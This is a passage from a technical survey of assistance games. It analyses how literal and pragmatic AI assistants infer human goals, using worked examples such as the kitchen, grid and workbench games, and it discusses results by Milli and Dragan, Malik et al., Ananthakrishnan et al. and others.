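The coordinator assumes that the human follows her rule perfectly. A year before the modified update, Fisac and colleagues had found a way to plan for both players when she is Boltzmann-rational. Her choice depends on the value of each action, that value depends on what the assistant will do given its next belief, and the belief depends on how she chooses. A solution is a fixed point, where all three are consistent. The planner still works backwards, so it has already computed the value of each belief at the next step. At the current step, it searches for an interpretation of her actions that is correct given how she responds to it. The assistant then takes the action with the highest expected value under its belief, allowing for what it may learn later.

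In the red and blue button example, suppose both colours are equally likely, the right object is worth 1, pressing either button is free, and β = 2.5. If the assistant fetches the colour the human presses, she presses the right button with probability e^2.5/(e^2.5 + 1), or about 0.92. After a blue press, the assistant believes she wants blue with probability 0.92 and fetches blue, so these strategies form a fixed point. The crossed code, in which each button stands for the other colour, is a second fixed point, also worth 0.92. A third is the no-information equilibrium, in which the assistant always fetches blue, she presses at random and the pair earns 0.5. Working backwards with a fixed-point condition can therefore lead to a bad equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed point need not be unique and leave the choice among fixed points to future research.

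The success rates given earlier for different values of β come from a cooking game called ChefWorld, where only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In a version with two recipes, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad, which contains spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, and they finish the meal. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe. With four recipes and a perfectly rational human, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair always succeeded, while the literal pair succeeded 71% of the time.

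Malik and colleagues can also handle a noisy human by replacing the maximum in their update with an average over her likely actions. They don't have to solve for a fixed point, because their plans specify a response to each action instead of each belief. The human's choices don't have to follow a Boltzmann model, as long as their probabilities depend only on the values of her actions. Malik and colleagues also note that Fisac and colleagues compute values on a grid of beliefs, which doesn't guarantee an optimal solution.

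Their proof of optimality relies on a rational human picking the highest-value action, so it doesn't carry over to a noisy human. Suppose the human's right action leads to a reward of 10. After a wrong action, the assistant can either repair the mistake, for a total of 8, or give up, for a total of 0. With β = 1 and an assistant that repairs, she makes the mistake 12% of the time and the average reward is 9.76. If she knows that the assistant will give up, she almost never makes the mistake, and the average is above 9.99. The best plan in advance therefore includes a response that is bad under every goal, and a planner that discards such responses as it works backwards will miss that plan. Few designers would want it, since its advantage depends on the human knowing about the threat and on β being right.

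### What remains hard

The modified update no longer searches over the human's rules, but it still has to search over the assistant's plans. In the kitchen with two ingredients, there are 81 plans for two steps, about 1.6 million for three and about 10¹⁹ for four, before the planner discards any. Discarding plans helps, but solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, as Fisac and colleagues point out, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still considered planning over beliefs too slow to use during a task, so they looked for games that one round can solve.

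Having many goals is also a problem, because each plan needs a value for every goal. This is easy with six recipes, but the building game in *AssistanceZero* has so many goals that it is impossible.

The other difficulty is that the human has to play her part, and a faster computer wouldn't help with that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both players with a coordinated policy, although they suggest that the computed policy could help to train people as teachers. In the kitchen example, under the plan in the table above, a person who wants a sandwich and sensibly starts with bread gets tomatoes from the assistant, and nothing she does afterwards can save the meal. If the assistant always prepared meat and then bread, she could start with bread and leave the second unit of bread to the assistant. Both plans earn the maximum if the human behaves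 as the planner assumes, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer one. A designer could break such ties by also scoring each plan with a human who doesn't know the code.

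## When the real human reasons at a different level

The joint plan for the kitchen fails if the cook doesn't know that waiting is a signal. Iterated best response has a similar weakness. R1 suits a human who ignores the assistant and R3 suits a human who teaches it, but an engineer has to choose an assistant before knowing who will use it. Milli and Dragan used a proof and then data from people to examine whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to treat a literal person as a teacher.

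### The ranking and its proof

Write U for the payoff that both players share. It can be the expected reward J or, if the assistant only has to report the goal, the accuracy of its report. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff,

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3).

Each inequality follows from the way the recursion builds one of the policies:

- R3 is a best response to H2, so R1 can't do better with H2 than R3 does.
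- H2 is an improving response to R1, so she does at least as well with R1 as H0 does.
- R1 is a best response to H0, so R3 can't do better with H0 than R1 does.

The first two steps are the same as in the proof that alternating best responses never lowers the reward. The third covers a human who stays at H0 while the assistant moves to a higher level. The same argument ranks H2, R3, H4 and R5. It doesn't rank assistants that are further ahead of the human, so H0 might do better or worse with R5 than with R3.

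By this ranking, a literal assistant with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assistant may be the safer choice. But the two mismatched pairs contain different people as well as different assistants, and the engineer can't choose the people. For literal users R1 is at least as good as R3, and for pedagogic users R3 is at least as good as R1. If a share s of users are pedagogic and the rest are literal, R3 earns more on average when

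s · [U(H2, R3) − U(H2, R1)] > (1 − s) · [U(H0, R1) − U(H0, R3)].

The ranking guarantees that neither bracket is negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger. In the supplies game both are zero because R1 and R3 are the same policy.

The ranking gives firmer support to another suggestion by Milli and Dragan, to build assistants that people find easier to teach. A person who moves from H0 to H2 can't lower the payoff when the assistant is R1, while an assistant that moves from R1 to R3 can't raise it when the person is H0.

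### Sixty people on a grid

The data come from *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, in which sixty people recruited online moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the end was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe and received two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a second person would watch their demonstration, apply what they learned from it to a different grid, and add to the demonstrator's bonus.

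The first group took efficient routes. The teaching group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. White tiles were always safe, so a learner could learn nothing from them.

Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic assistant. H0 and H2 are both Boltzmann-rational, but H2 also receives a bonus at each step, proportional to the increase in R1's belief in the true reward function. Without discounting, these increases add up to R1's final belief minus its initial belief, so the total bonus depends on what R1 has learned by the end. Both assistants started with all eight reward functions equally likely and guessed the most probable one at the end.

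With simulated humans, R3 guessed better than R1 when the human was H2, as the theory requires. With real people, R3 did significantly worse on the literal group's demonstrations than R1 did on the teaching group's, which also fits the proof. But R1 did slightly better than R3 even on the teaching group's demonstrations. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that interpreting teachers literally is better. It matters more that R3's expected advantage did not appear, even though the parameters of its human model were chosen to match people's demonstrations.

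Perhaps some people asked to teach didn't. When Milli and Dragan compared the two models for each participant, H0 was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group, and H2 was the better fit for 70.0% of the teaching group. With about 30 people in a group, the 70.0% figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers then simulated a teaching group in which only 70% followed H2. R3's accuracy fell to 90%, while R1's hardly changed.

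In another model, each person follows H2's rule with probability α at every step and H0's rule otherwise. The single value of α that best fitted the whole teaching group was 0.5, and R3 still guessed correctly 97% of the time in simulations with that value. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted one participant, accuracy again fell to 90%. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than an average tendency to follow H0's literal rule half the time.

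Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure model. This is probably partly because a demonstration's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a single step with near-zero probability under a pure model ruins the fit. Mixing in 1% of the other rule prevents this whenever the step is plausible under that rule. The better fit is therefore only weak evidence that people switch between the two ways of acting.

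These mixtures do not explain the whole result either. In the simulations, R3 lost ten percentage points but still outperformed R1. When Milli and Dragan gave R3 the step-by-step mixture as its model of the human, it did no better on the real demonstrations. People evidently differ from H2 in some further way that the researchers did not identify. They recommend R1 mainly because it seemed less sensitive to such unknown differences, though the evidence for this comes from one task and one model of teaching.

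### Predicting actions and inferring goals

Milli and Dragan show with a small example that giving R3 a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can make its inferences worse. The example has two goals, three possible demonstrations (called A, B and C here) and nine observations. It compares two models that make the same predictions for people with goal 1 but different predictions for people with goal 2.

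| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal 2, times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Goal 1, probability in both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal 2, probability in the first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal 2, probability in the second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model gives the nine demonstrations a joint probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. This is four times the second model's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, so the first model predicts them better.

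Suppose an assistant uses each model to infer the goals, starting with both goals equally likely. A always means goal 1 and C always means goal 2, so the models can differ only on the three observations of B. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after B, so the three true goals get a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Two of the three people who chose B did have goal 2, so the joint probability is (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148, and the assistant infers the goals better with the second model. The paper mistakenly prints the exponent on 2/3 as 3, which would reverse the result.

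The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It scores lower than the second in this example only because the prior is poor. Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, but its prior probability is 1/2. With a prior of 2/3 for goal 2, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128.

Even with a correct prior, a model that predicts a person's actions better can be worse at inferring her goal if both models being compared are imperfect. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, always uses her right hand, and presses the button that matches her goal 90% of the time. One model correctly predicts the hand but treats the choice of button as random. Given her goal, it assigns every press a probability of 0.5, so her choice provides no information about the goal. Another model correctly predicts how often she presses the matching button but assumes that she uses either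 hand equally often. It assigns each press a probability of at most 0.45, yet identifies her goal 90% of the time.

Something similar could happen on the grid. In many steps the person heads for the end regardless of which colours are safe, and a model could predict these steps well while misjudging the few detours that reveal the reward. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the human model directly to make the inferred goals as accurate as possible. They warn that this is harder to compute, because every evaluation involves all the goals the person might have had.

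### Matched and mismatched cooks

A year earlier, Malik and colleagues tested similar mismatches in simulation, using their kitchen game with three ingredients and four recipes. Their pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant come from planning for both players together, so they are not exactly H2 and R3. The literal pair is H0 and R1. Each human, literal or pedagogic, could be rational or Boltzmann-rational ("noisy" in the table), and each assistant expected one of these four humans. The table gives the proportion of correct meals.

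| Actual human | Assistant expects pedagogic, rational | Assistant expects pedagogic, noisy | Assistant expects literal, rational | Assistant expects literal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic, rational** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 |
| **Pedagogic, noisy** | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 |
| **Literal, rational** | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| **Literal, noisy** | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 |

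The human's behaviour matters much more than the choice among the first three assistants. Averaged over all four assistants, a rational human gets the right meal 94% of the time if she is pedagogic and 70% if she is literal. The first three assistants are within half a percentage point of one another when averaged over the four humans. Of the four assistants, the fourth does best with the noisy literal human it models and worst with the other three humans.

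The two mismatched pairs of rational players rank in the order that Milli and Dragan later proved. A literal assistant always succeeds with a pedagogic human, while a pragmatic assistant succeeds with a literal human 74.3% of the time. But the literal assistant succeeds with the literal human only 69.8% of the time. If it were an exact best response to her and success were the payoff, no other assistant could do better with her.

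Chance could explain the gap. Each run either succeeds or fails, and at these success rates a difference of 4.5 percentage points would need about 800 runs for each pair to reach two standard errors. The paper's margins of about 0.45 for these entries are roughly the spread of single runs, not the uncertainty of their average.

Approximate planning could also explain the result. Malik and colleagues needed the approximate planner POMCP for longer versions of the kitchen task, and point out that its solutions may not be optimal. An assistant computed this way could fall short of a best response to the human it expects. Another possible explanation is that the planners maximise discounted reward while the table reports the number of correct meals, and the best assistant by one measure need not be the best by the other. The result is therefore a poor reason to give literal people a pragmatic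 assistant.

The researchers repeated the test with twenty simulated humans. Each was either literal or pedagogic, followed one of five choice rules with different amounts of error, and either had or lacked a bias towards waiting. The pairs again succeeded much more often when the human was pedagogic.

A pilot study with twelve people gave the pragmatic assistant some support. Each participant cooked with both a pragmatic robot and a literal one, in games with two to five recipes and only two moves per player. They knew which robot expected to be taught. Over all the games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It was significantly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

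Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients that would eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, which is how a teacher would choose. The kitchen may make teaching easier than the grid does, because a player has only four first moves and a good signal is easy to spot. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. Most participants had a technical background, and all were between 18 and 25.

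### Is a pragmatic assistant easier to steer?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that accuracy is not the only concern. They argue that a pragmatic assistant gives the human more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is correct, and that it is less overconfident than a literal assistant.

Their block-building game provides a test. Suppose the assistant's prior probability for the low shape is 0.2. R1 then cancels the human's placement, so the tall shape gets finished whatever she does. R3 always puts its block at the side. A literal human who wants the low shape uses the side, and one who wants the tall shape uses the side or the top equally often. A pedagogic human uses the side only for the low shape and the top only for the tall one. The rewards are:

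| | She wants the low shape | She wants the tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with either human | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| R3 with a literal human | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| R3 with a pedagogic human | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averages are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2, in the same order as the ranking. R3 averages 0.4 less than R1 with a literal human and 0.4 more with a pedagogic human, so its average across users is higher when more than half of them are pedagogic.

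In general, for a prior b below 1/3, R3 does better than R1 when the pedagogic share exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold is 14% at a prior of 0.3, 78% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.01. It is high when very few people want the low shape because R3 then helps few people and hinders all the literal people who want the tall shape. For priors above 1/3, R1 also puts its block at the side, so choosing between R1 and R3 makes no difference.

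The case for R3 is stronger if the engineer cares about the people who do worst. With R1, people who want the low shape always get 0, and nothing they could do would change what R1 builds. With R3, the worst-off people are literal humans who want the tall shape. They average 1, and they could get 2 every time by using the top.

R1's average doesn't depend on how people reason, but R1 is more vulnerable than R3 to an error in the prior about what they want. Suppose the assistants still assume 0.2, but a fraction q of users want the low shape. If all users are literal, R1 earns 2(1 − q) and R3 earns 1 + q, so R3 is better when q is above 1/3. In this game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that R3 can be useful even when its model of the human is wrong.

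The test doesn't support a general claim that pragmatic assistants respond more to what people do, because R3's placement here is fixed. In other games, R3 can also be the overconfident one. If someone in the grass example takes the pavement out of indifference, an R3 that expects perfect teaching becomes certain that she wants it to keep off the grass. R1 still assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed. If she walks on the grass the next day, R1 correctly concludes that it is allowed. R3 can't, because it has already assigned that possibility zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. R3 would avoid this problem if its model of H2 allowed for mistakes.

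### How many steps people take

The comparison between R1 and R3 thus depends partly on how many users teach. People can teach when asked. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants walked to one of three possible goals on a small grid. For two of these goals, one way of arriving made the destination clearer than another. Participants asked to show a partner the reward's location chose the clearer way in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only collecting the reward. They did so even though reaching the goal would have revealed the reward's location anyway.

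On the coloured grid, the pedagogic model fitted the teaching group better than an ordinary planning model did, even when the planning model allowed for noise, so the detours were not just careless walking. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which is a literal learner, learned more from the teaching group than from the other group. This result with real people supports the second inequality in the ranking, that H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does.

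In both experiments, the people who taught were told to teach and could earn a bonus if their partner did well. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued that teaching by demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. A user who doesn't know that her assistant is learning from her has no reason to add pauses or detours to help it.

Economists have measured depth of reasoning in games between strangers. The main illustration in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, they average 50, so the best reply is about 33, the best reply to that is about 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. Groups usually average between 20 and 35, which suggests that most players stop after a step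 or two.

In Camerer and colleagues' model, players who take no steps choose at random, and the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with a single parameter, its mean. The median estimate of that mean over 24 sets of data from this game was 1.61, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for many other games. With a mean of 1.5, 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

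Applying these figures to assistance games takes some guesswork. A person who takes one step has no reason to teach, because she is responding to an assistant that does no thinking and so learns nothing from her. Suppose everyone who takes fewer than two steps is literal and the other 44% of people are H2. In the block game with a prior of 0.2, R3 would then average about 1.55, just below R1's 1.6. With the 70% found in the teaching group on the grid, R3 would average 1.76. The available estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and neither comes from people using an assistant in everyday life.

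A new user also may not follow the joint optimum, even though it is an equilibrium. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), reports that models with a few levels of reasoning often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

An assistant could try to work out each user's level from her behaviour. Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, studied about 200 people playing a ten-round investment game. In each round, an investor could send money to a trustee, the amount tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. From these choices, the researchers estimated whether each person reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and found a mixture.

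When Ray and colleagues tested their method on simulated players with known levels, it often placed selfish trustees at level 2 when they were at level 1. Such trustees return generous amounts early to attract more investment, which makes them look more strategic than they are. The method had to infer both people's motives and their depth of reasoning from the same choices, and an assistant would have the same difficulty. If a user makes a detour over purple tiles, she may like purple, or she may be showing that purple is safe.

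### Responding to a mixture of levels

The assistant doesn't have to assume a single level. It can hold a belief over combinations of goal and level, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. If a share s of users are pedagogic in the block game, then after a placement at the side its belief in the low shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s)/2).

At s = 0 this is R1's belief, and at s = 1 it is certainty, as for R3. It passes 1/2 when s exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), the same threshold as before. The mixed assistant therefore acts like R1 when few users are pedagogic and like R3 when many are. In this game it can't outperform the better of R1 and R3, and it can do worse if the engineer misjudges s. With a prior of 0.2, an engineer who assumes that 70% of users are pedagogic when only 30% are gets R3's behaviour and an average of 1.44 instead of 1.6.

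A mixture is more useful when an action reveals the user's level as well as her goal. In the sandwich and soup game of Malik and colleagues, only a pedagogic cook begins by waiting, and only a literal one begins with bread. An assistant that allows for both levels can treat waiting as a sign that the cook wants a sandwich. If it sees bread, it can use the literal reading, which slightly favours a sandwich, instead of having to respond with tomatoes.

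In the model of Camerer and colleagues, each player responds to a mixture of lower levels. Someone who takes three steps of reasoning expects to meet people who take none, one or two, in realistic proportions. They also considered a version in which each player expects everyone else to be exactly one step behind, as in the recursion. This version fitted the data about as well, but it made implausible predictions in some games. In a market-entry game, for example, successive levels alternated between entering and staying out.

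In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked people to predict how others had played. Participants often expected a few naive players and some who respond to the naive ones. A human who teaches may be just as unsure about her assistant's level. H2 is certain she faces R1, but a real teacher might choose a signal that works tolerably well with both R1 and R3.

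*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating the mixture during play. The agent starts with an estimate of the average level and revises it after every round by averaging the observed levels with those of some imaginary earlier rounds. With two imaginary rounds whose levels add up to 3, the first estimate is 1.5. If the other player then acts at level 2 in four rounds, the estimate becomes (3 + 8)/(2 + 4), or about 1.83. The agent computes its response to the mixture with QMDP, so it gives actions no extra value for revealing the other player's level.

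Zhu and colleagues left experiments to later work. Their formula takes the level played in each round as known, but a single action often fits several levels. In the block game, a literal human and a pedagogic human who both want the low shape put their block in the same place, so an assistant that watches only these two can never tell them apart.

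## Two players who learn each other's behaviour over repeated rounds

So far, the designer has worked out the players' responses to each other before they act. A person and an assistant who work together every day can adapt to each other's actual behaviour, so the designer depends less on a guess about how deeply the person reasons. However, each player is learning about someone who is also changing, and in the button game simultaneous updates kept the two mismatched indefinitely. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this with a pair of learning rules that guarantee a minimum shared reward in the long run.

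### The repeated game

Their game has T short rounds. In each round, the human sees her goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The goal can change every round, so learning it once gives the assistant no lasting benefit. But the assistant can reuse what it learns about the meaning of her actions, for instance that two knocks on the table call for the pliers.

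The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the 2016 definition doesn't allow. It doesn't know the goal, so it can't work out what reward a different response would have produced. The human can, because she knows both the goal and the reward function.

To measure success, the researchers compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. The α-assistance regret is

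α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r_t,

where π_A is the assistant's policy, θ_t is the goal in round t and r_t is the reward the players actually received. If this quantity grows more slowly than T, the players earn at least a fraction α of the best fixed pair's reward in the long run. Their policies don't have to settle down. The learning rules achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

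### Three goals and two signals

A small game shows where this fraction comes from. A person at a workbench wants to drive a nail, pull out a tack or turn a bolt, each equally often. She can knock once or twice, and the assistant then hands her one tool. The knocks don't affect the reward, which depends only on the goal and the tool:

| She wants to | Hammer | Pliers | Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|
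| Drive a nail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull out a tack | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn a bolt | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

An assistant policy assigns one tool to each knock. She chooses the knock that brings the more useful tool for her goal, so a policy's value for a goal is the higher of its two tools' entries in that goal's row. Summed over the three goals, this value is 2.8 for hammer and pliers, 2.3 for hammer and spanner, and 2 for pliers and spanner. If both knocks bring the same tool, the total is 1.8 for pliers, 1.3 for the hammer and 1 for the spanner.

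A tool adds less when she can already get another that does part of its job. The spanner is worth 1 on its own, but adding it to the pliers raises the total by only 0.2. Mathematicians call this pattern of diminishing returns submodularity. It makes the assistant's problem a coverage problem, in which a few answers must serve as many goals as possible.

Suppose the assistant starts by answering one knock with the hammer and two with the spanner. She knocks once for the nail and the tack, and twice for the bolt. The hammer is the assistant's best answer to one knock, because it earns 1.3 over those two goals and the pliers earn 1. The spanner is its best answer to two knocks. Iterated best response therefore stops here, with a total of 2.3. There are no ties, so breaking ties differently wouldn't help.

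If the assistant brings the pliers instead of the spanner and the human's policy stays fixed, the total falls to 2.1, since she still knocks once for the tack. If she readjusts before anyone scores the change, she knocks twice for the tack as well, and the total rises to 2.8. Changing one answer and letting her readjust before scoring also leads out of the no-information equilibrium, in which both knocks bring the pliers.

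### Where 1 − 1/e comes from

Suppose a designer has k free signals and fills in the assistant's answers one at a time, always choosing the answer that adds the most value. At each step, adding all k answers of the best policy would close the remaining gap to the optimum. By diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so the best next answer closes at least 1/k of it. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum. This is 1/4 for two signals and 8/27 for three, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The designer therefore gets at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum. In the workbench example, this method finds the best policy by picking the pliers first and then the hammer.

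The argument fails if her actions also affect the reward. Closing the gap may then require a different answer to an action that already has one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore begin with an easier problem, in which the answer to an action can be a mixture, such as half hammer and half pliers. They then draw one answer for each action, using the mixture as probabilities.

The easier problem gives a goal full credit once the answers that serve it have weights adding up to 1. If those weights are 1/k for each of k actions, independent draws all miss the goal with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is again at most 1/e. To handle partial rewards, the researchers split each goal into layers. For example, turning the bolt earns 0.8 if she can get the pliers or the spanner, and another 0.2 if she can get the spanner.

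The easier problem has a value of 2.8 when the answer to each knock is half hammer and half pliers. Drawing a tool separately for each knock gives one of each half the time, two hammers a quarter of the time and two pliers a quarter of the time. The average value is 2.175, or 78% of 2.8. The paper's pseudocode for this step replaces all the answers together, which would only ever give two hammers or two pliers. The average would then be 1.55, or 55%, which is below the guaranteed 63%. The theorem doesn't depend on this error, because the earlier rounding method that the researchers cite exchanges answers one at a time.

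No fast algorithm is likely to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in every game. The evidence comes from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum for this problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game with a goal for each element, an assistant action for each set and k free signals. Fast learning rules that guaranteed a better fraction in these games would also achieve it for maximum coverage, after a manageable number of practice rounds. This would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect.

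The same limit applies to any fast version of iterated best response, but it concerns the hardest large games. In the workbench game, a designer can check all nine assistant policies. The guarantee can also be weak in an easy game like this one. The best pair averages 0.93 per round, and 63% of that is 0.59, slightly less than the 0.6 an assistant would average if it ignored the knocks and always handed over the pliers.

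### How each player learns

The human does the harder calculation. In every round she

1. uses the goals of all past rounds to compute a joint plan, consisting of an answer to each of her actions and her own best action for each goal;
2. takes the action that this plan gives for her current goal.

The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action. After two knocks, for example, it uses the learner for two knocks to choose which tool to hand over, then updates only that learner with the reward. The assistant doesn't need to know the reward function or even the possible goals, but the human has to know the reward function and all the assistant's possible actions.

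The human never looks at what the assistant does. If two knocks mean pliers in her plan, she keeps knocking twice for a tack even while the assistant hands her spanners. This prevents the endless switching of the button game, because only the assistant adapts to its partner. Real people would probably react to the spanners, and few could compute the joint plan. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

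Her plan changes as she sees more goals, and after each change the assistant has to relearn some of its answers. To keep changes rare, the researchers use an optimisation method that usually keeps its previous solution. They also use the same random numbers for the draws in every round, so an unchanged mixture always gives an unchanged policy. The regret is then at most the shortfall of the joint plan plus the loss from the assistant's relearning.

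Over T rounds, the plan changes on the order of √T times. With S changes, the assistant's total loss grows like √(S·T), which is T^(3/4) when S is √T. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If each player has ten actions, the main term of the bound falls below 0.1 per round only after 10¹² rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Actual learning could be much faster than this worst case.

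The paper's bounds appear to allow a better rate with the same components. The joint plan's shortfall is of order √T + T/S, so fewer changes make the plan worse but reduce how much the assistant has to relearn. If S is about T^(1/3), the plan's shortfall and the loss from relearning are both of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

The theorem by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues requires the assistant to have low tracking regret, which compares it with a sequence of policies that changes several times. This is a stronger condition than the one in their abstract, which says that the assistant can use any no-regret algorithm. An ordinary no-regret learner only has to do about as well as the best single policy over all rounds, so it can adapt too slowly when the human changes her plan.

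### Announcing a new plan

The regret falls to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the players agree beforehand on a random string of human actions that signals a change of plan and a code that translates the actions after it into a complete assistant policy. Whenever her plan changes, the human plays the string and then uses the code to spell out the assistant's new policy, which the assistant follows until the next announcement.

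With ten actions for each player and a million rounds, the string has 12 actions and the policy takes another 10, so each change takes 22 rounds and the assistant doesn't have to learn by trial and error. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because even an assistant that only has to work out which of two goals is slightly more common needs many rounds.

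This faster method requires the players to share a language before the first round, so it assumes that part of the coordination problem is already solved. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the players can reach the same rate without a shared language.

Both methods also assume that the goals don't depend on what the players have done. Suppose there are N goals and N − 1 free signals, and an adversary picks each goal after studying all past play. Because the players randomise separately, the adversary can limit their average reward to 1/2, although the best fixed pair in hindsight would have earned at least (N − 1)/N. With five or more goals, 1/2 is less than even 63% of that. Users' goals often depend on what the assistant just did, even though users are not adversaries. For example, someone who receives the wrong tool still needs the right one in the next round. The guarantee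 doesn't cover such cases.

### When the assistant commits first

In the workbench game, the human leads and the assistant learns to follow. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) reverses these roles. The assistant announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the human responds. Her goal stays the same across episodes, and the assistant never sees the reward.

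In one test game, the human steers a cart through a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards whose positions only she knows. All the doors between cells are locked, but at each step the assistant can open two of the four doors around the cart. The assistant's policy therefore determines a maze, and the human's route through it is evidence about where the rewards are.

The announcement solves the problem of agreeing on a code, because she knows how the assistant will act. If it commits to its half of a joint optimum and she responds optimally, they earn the optimal reward. The difficulty is that the assistant doesn't know which reward function to plan for, so it repeats these steps:

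1. It commits to a policy and observes her complete response.
2. It rules out every reward function under which that response would not have been optimal.
3. It picks one of the remaining reward functions and computes a joint optimum for it.
4. It commits to its half of that joint optimum in the next episode.

In this game the reward depends only on the state, so the conditions in step 2 are linear and a standard linear program can find a reward function that meets them.

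Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret converges to zero with probability 1, but they give no rate. Their proof requires the human to respond optimally and break ties at random. It also requires that whenever the assistant's plan is optimal for its guess of the reward but not for the true reward, at least one of her best responses is suboptimal under that guess, so that her behaviour can expose the mistake. This condition fails if, for example, the assistant alone chooses between two rooms and her actions make no difference.

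They also prove that an assistant with unlimited power over the environment could learn the reward function in a single episode, up to its scale and an added constant. But the environment in the proof depends on the true reward, so the assistant can use this result only to check a guess. The environment also leaves the human indifferent between her actions in every state but one, so whether the check succeeds can depend on how she breaks these ties.

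In simulations, the assistant's regret fell well below that of a standard method given only the human's response to one random policy. The researchers also tested a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10, letting the assistant see only the path she took in each episode. In that test, the assistant learned more from new environments than from repeated paths through the same one.

The method still interprets the human's behaviour literally, because it assumes that she maximises the reward of the current episode. If she accepted a lower reward now to teach the assistant something useful for later, step 2 would permanently rule out her true reward function. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that when the human is Boltzmann-rational, so that her choices are noisy, there may be no policy that is best to commit to from every starting state. For example, the earlier threat to give up after a mistake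 helps only if she hasn't made the mistake yet.

### When the human can overrule the assistant

A person can usually see what an assistant is about to do but doesn't know its whole policy. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study an assistant that proposes one action at a time. The human either allows the action or overrides it and incurs a penalty. The players may disagree about the task, such as how likely accidents are or how much future rewards count. The setting is therefore not strictly an assistance game, and alternating best responses could lower either player's reward.

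The assistant has to predict when she will override it, which depends on what she expects it to do next. If she modelled the assistant as fully as it models her, the infinite hierarchy of beliefs would return. Çelikok and colleagues cut it short by assuming that she is optimistic and expects the assistant to do what she considers best from the next step on. She then overrides a proposal exactly when

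value of her best action − value of the proposed action > cost of overriding.

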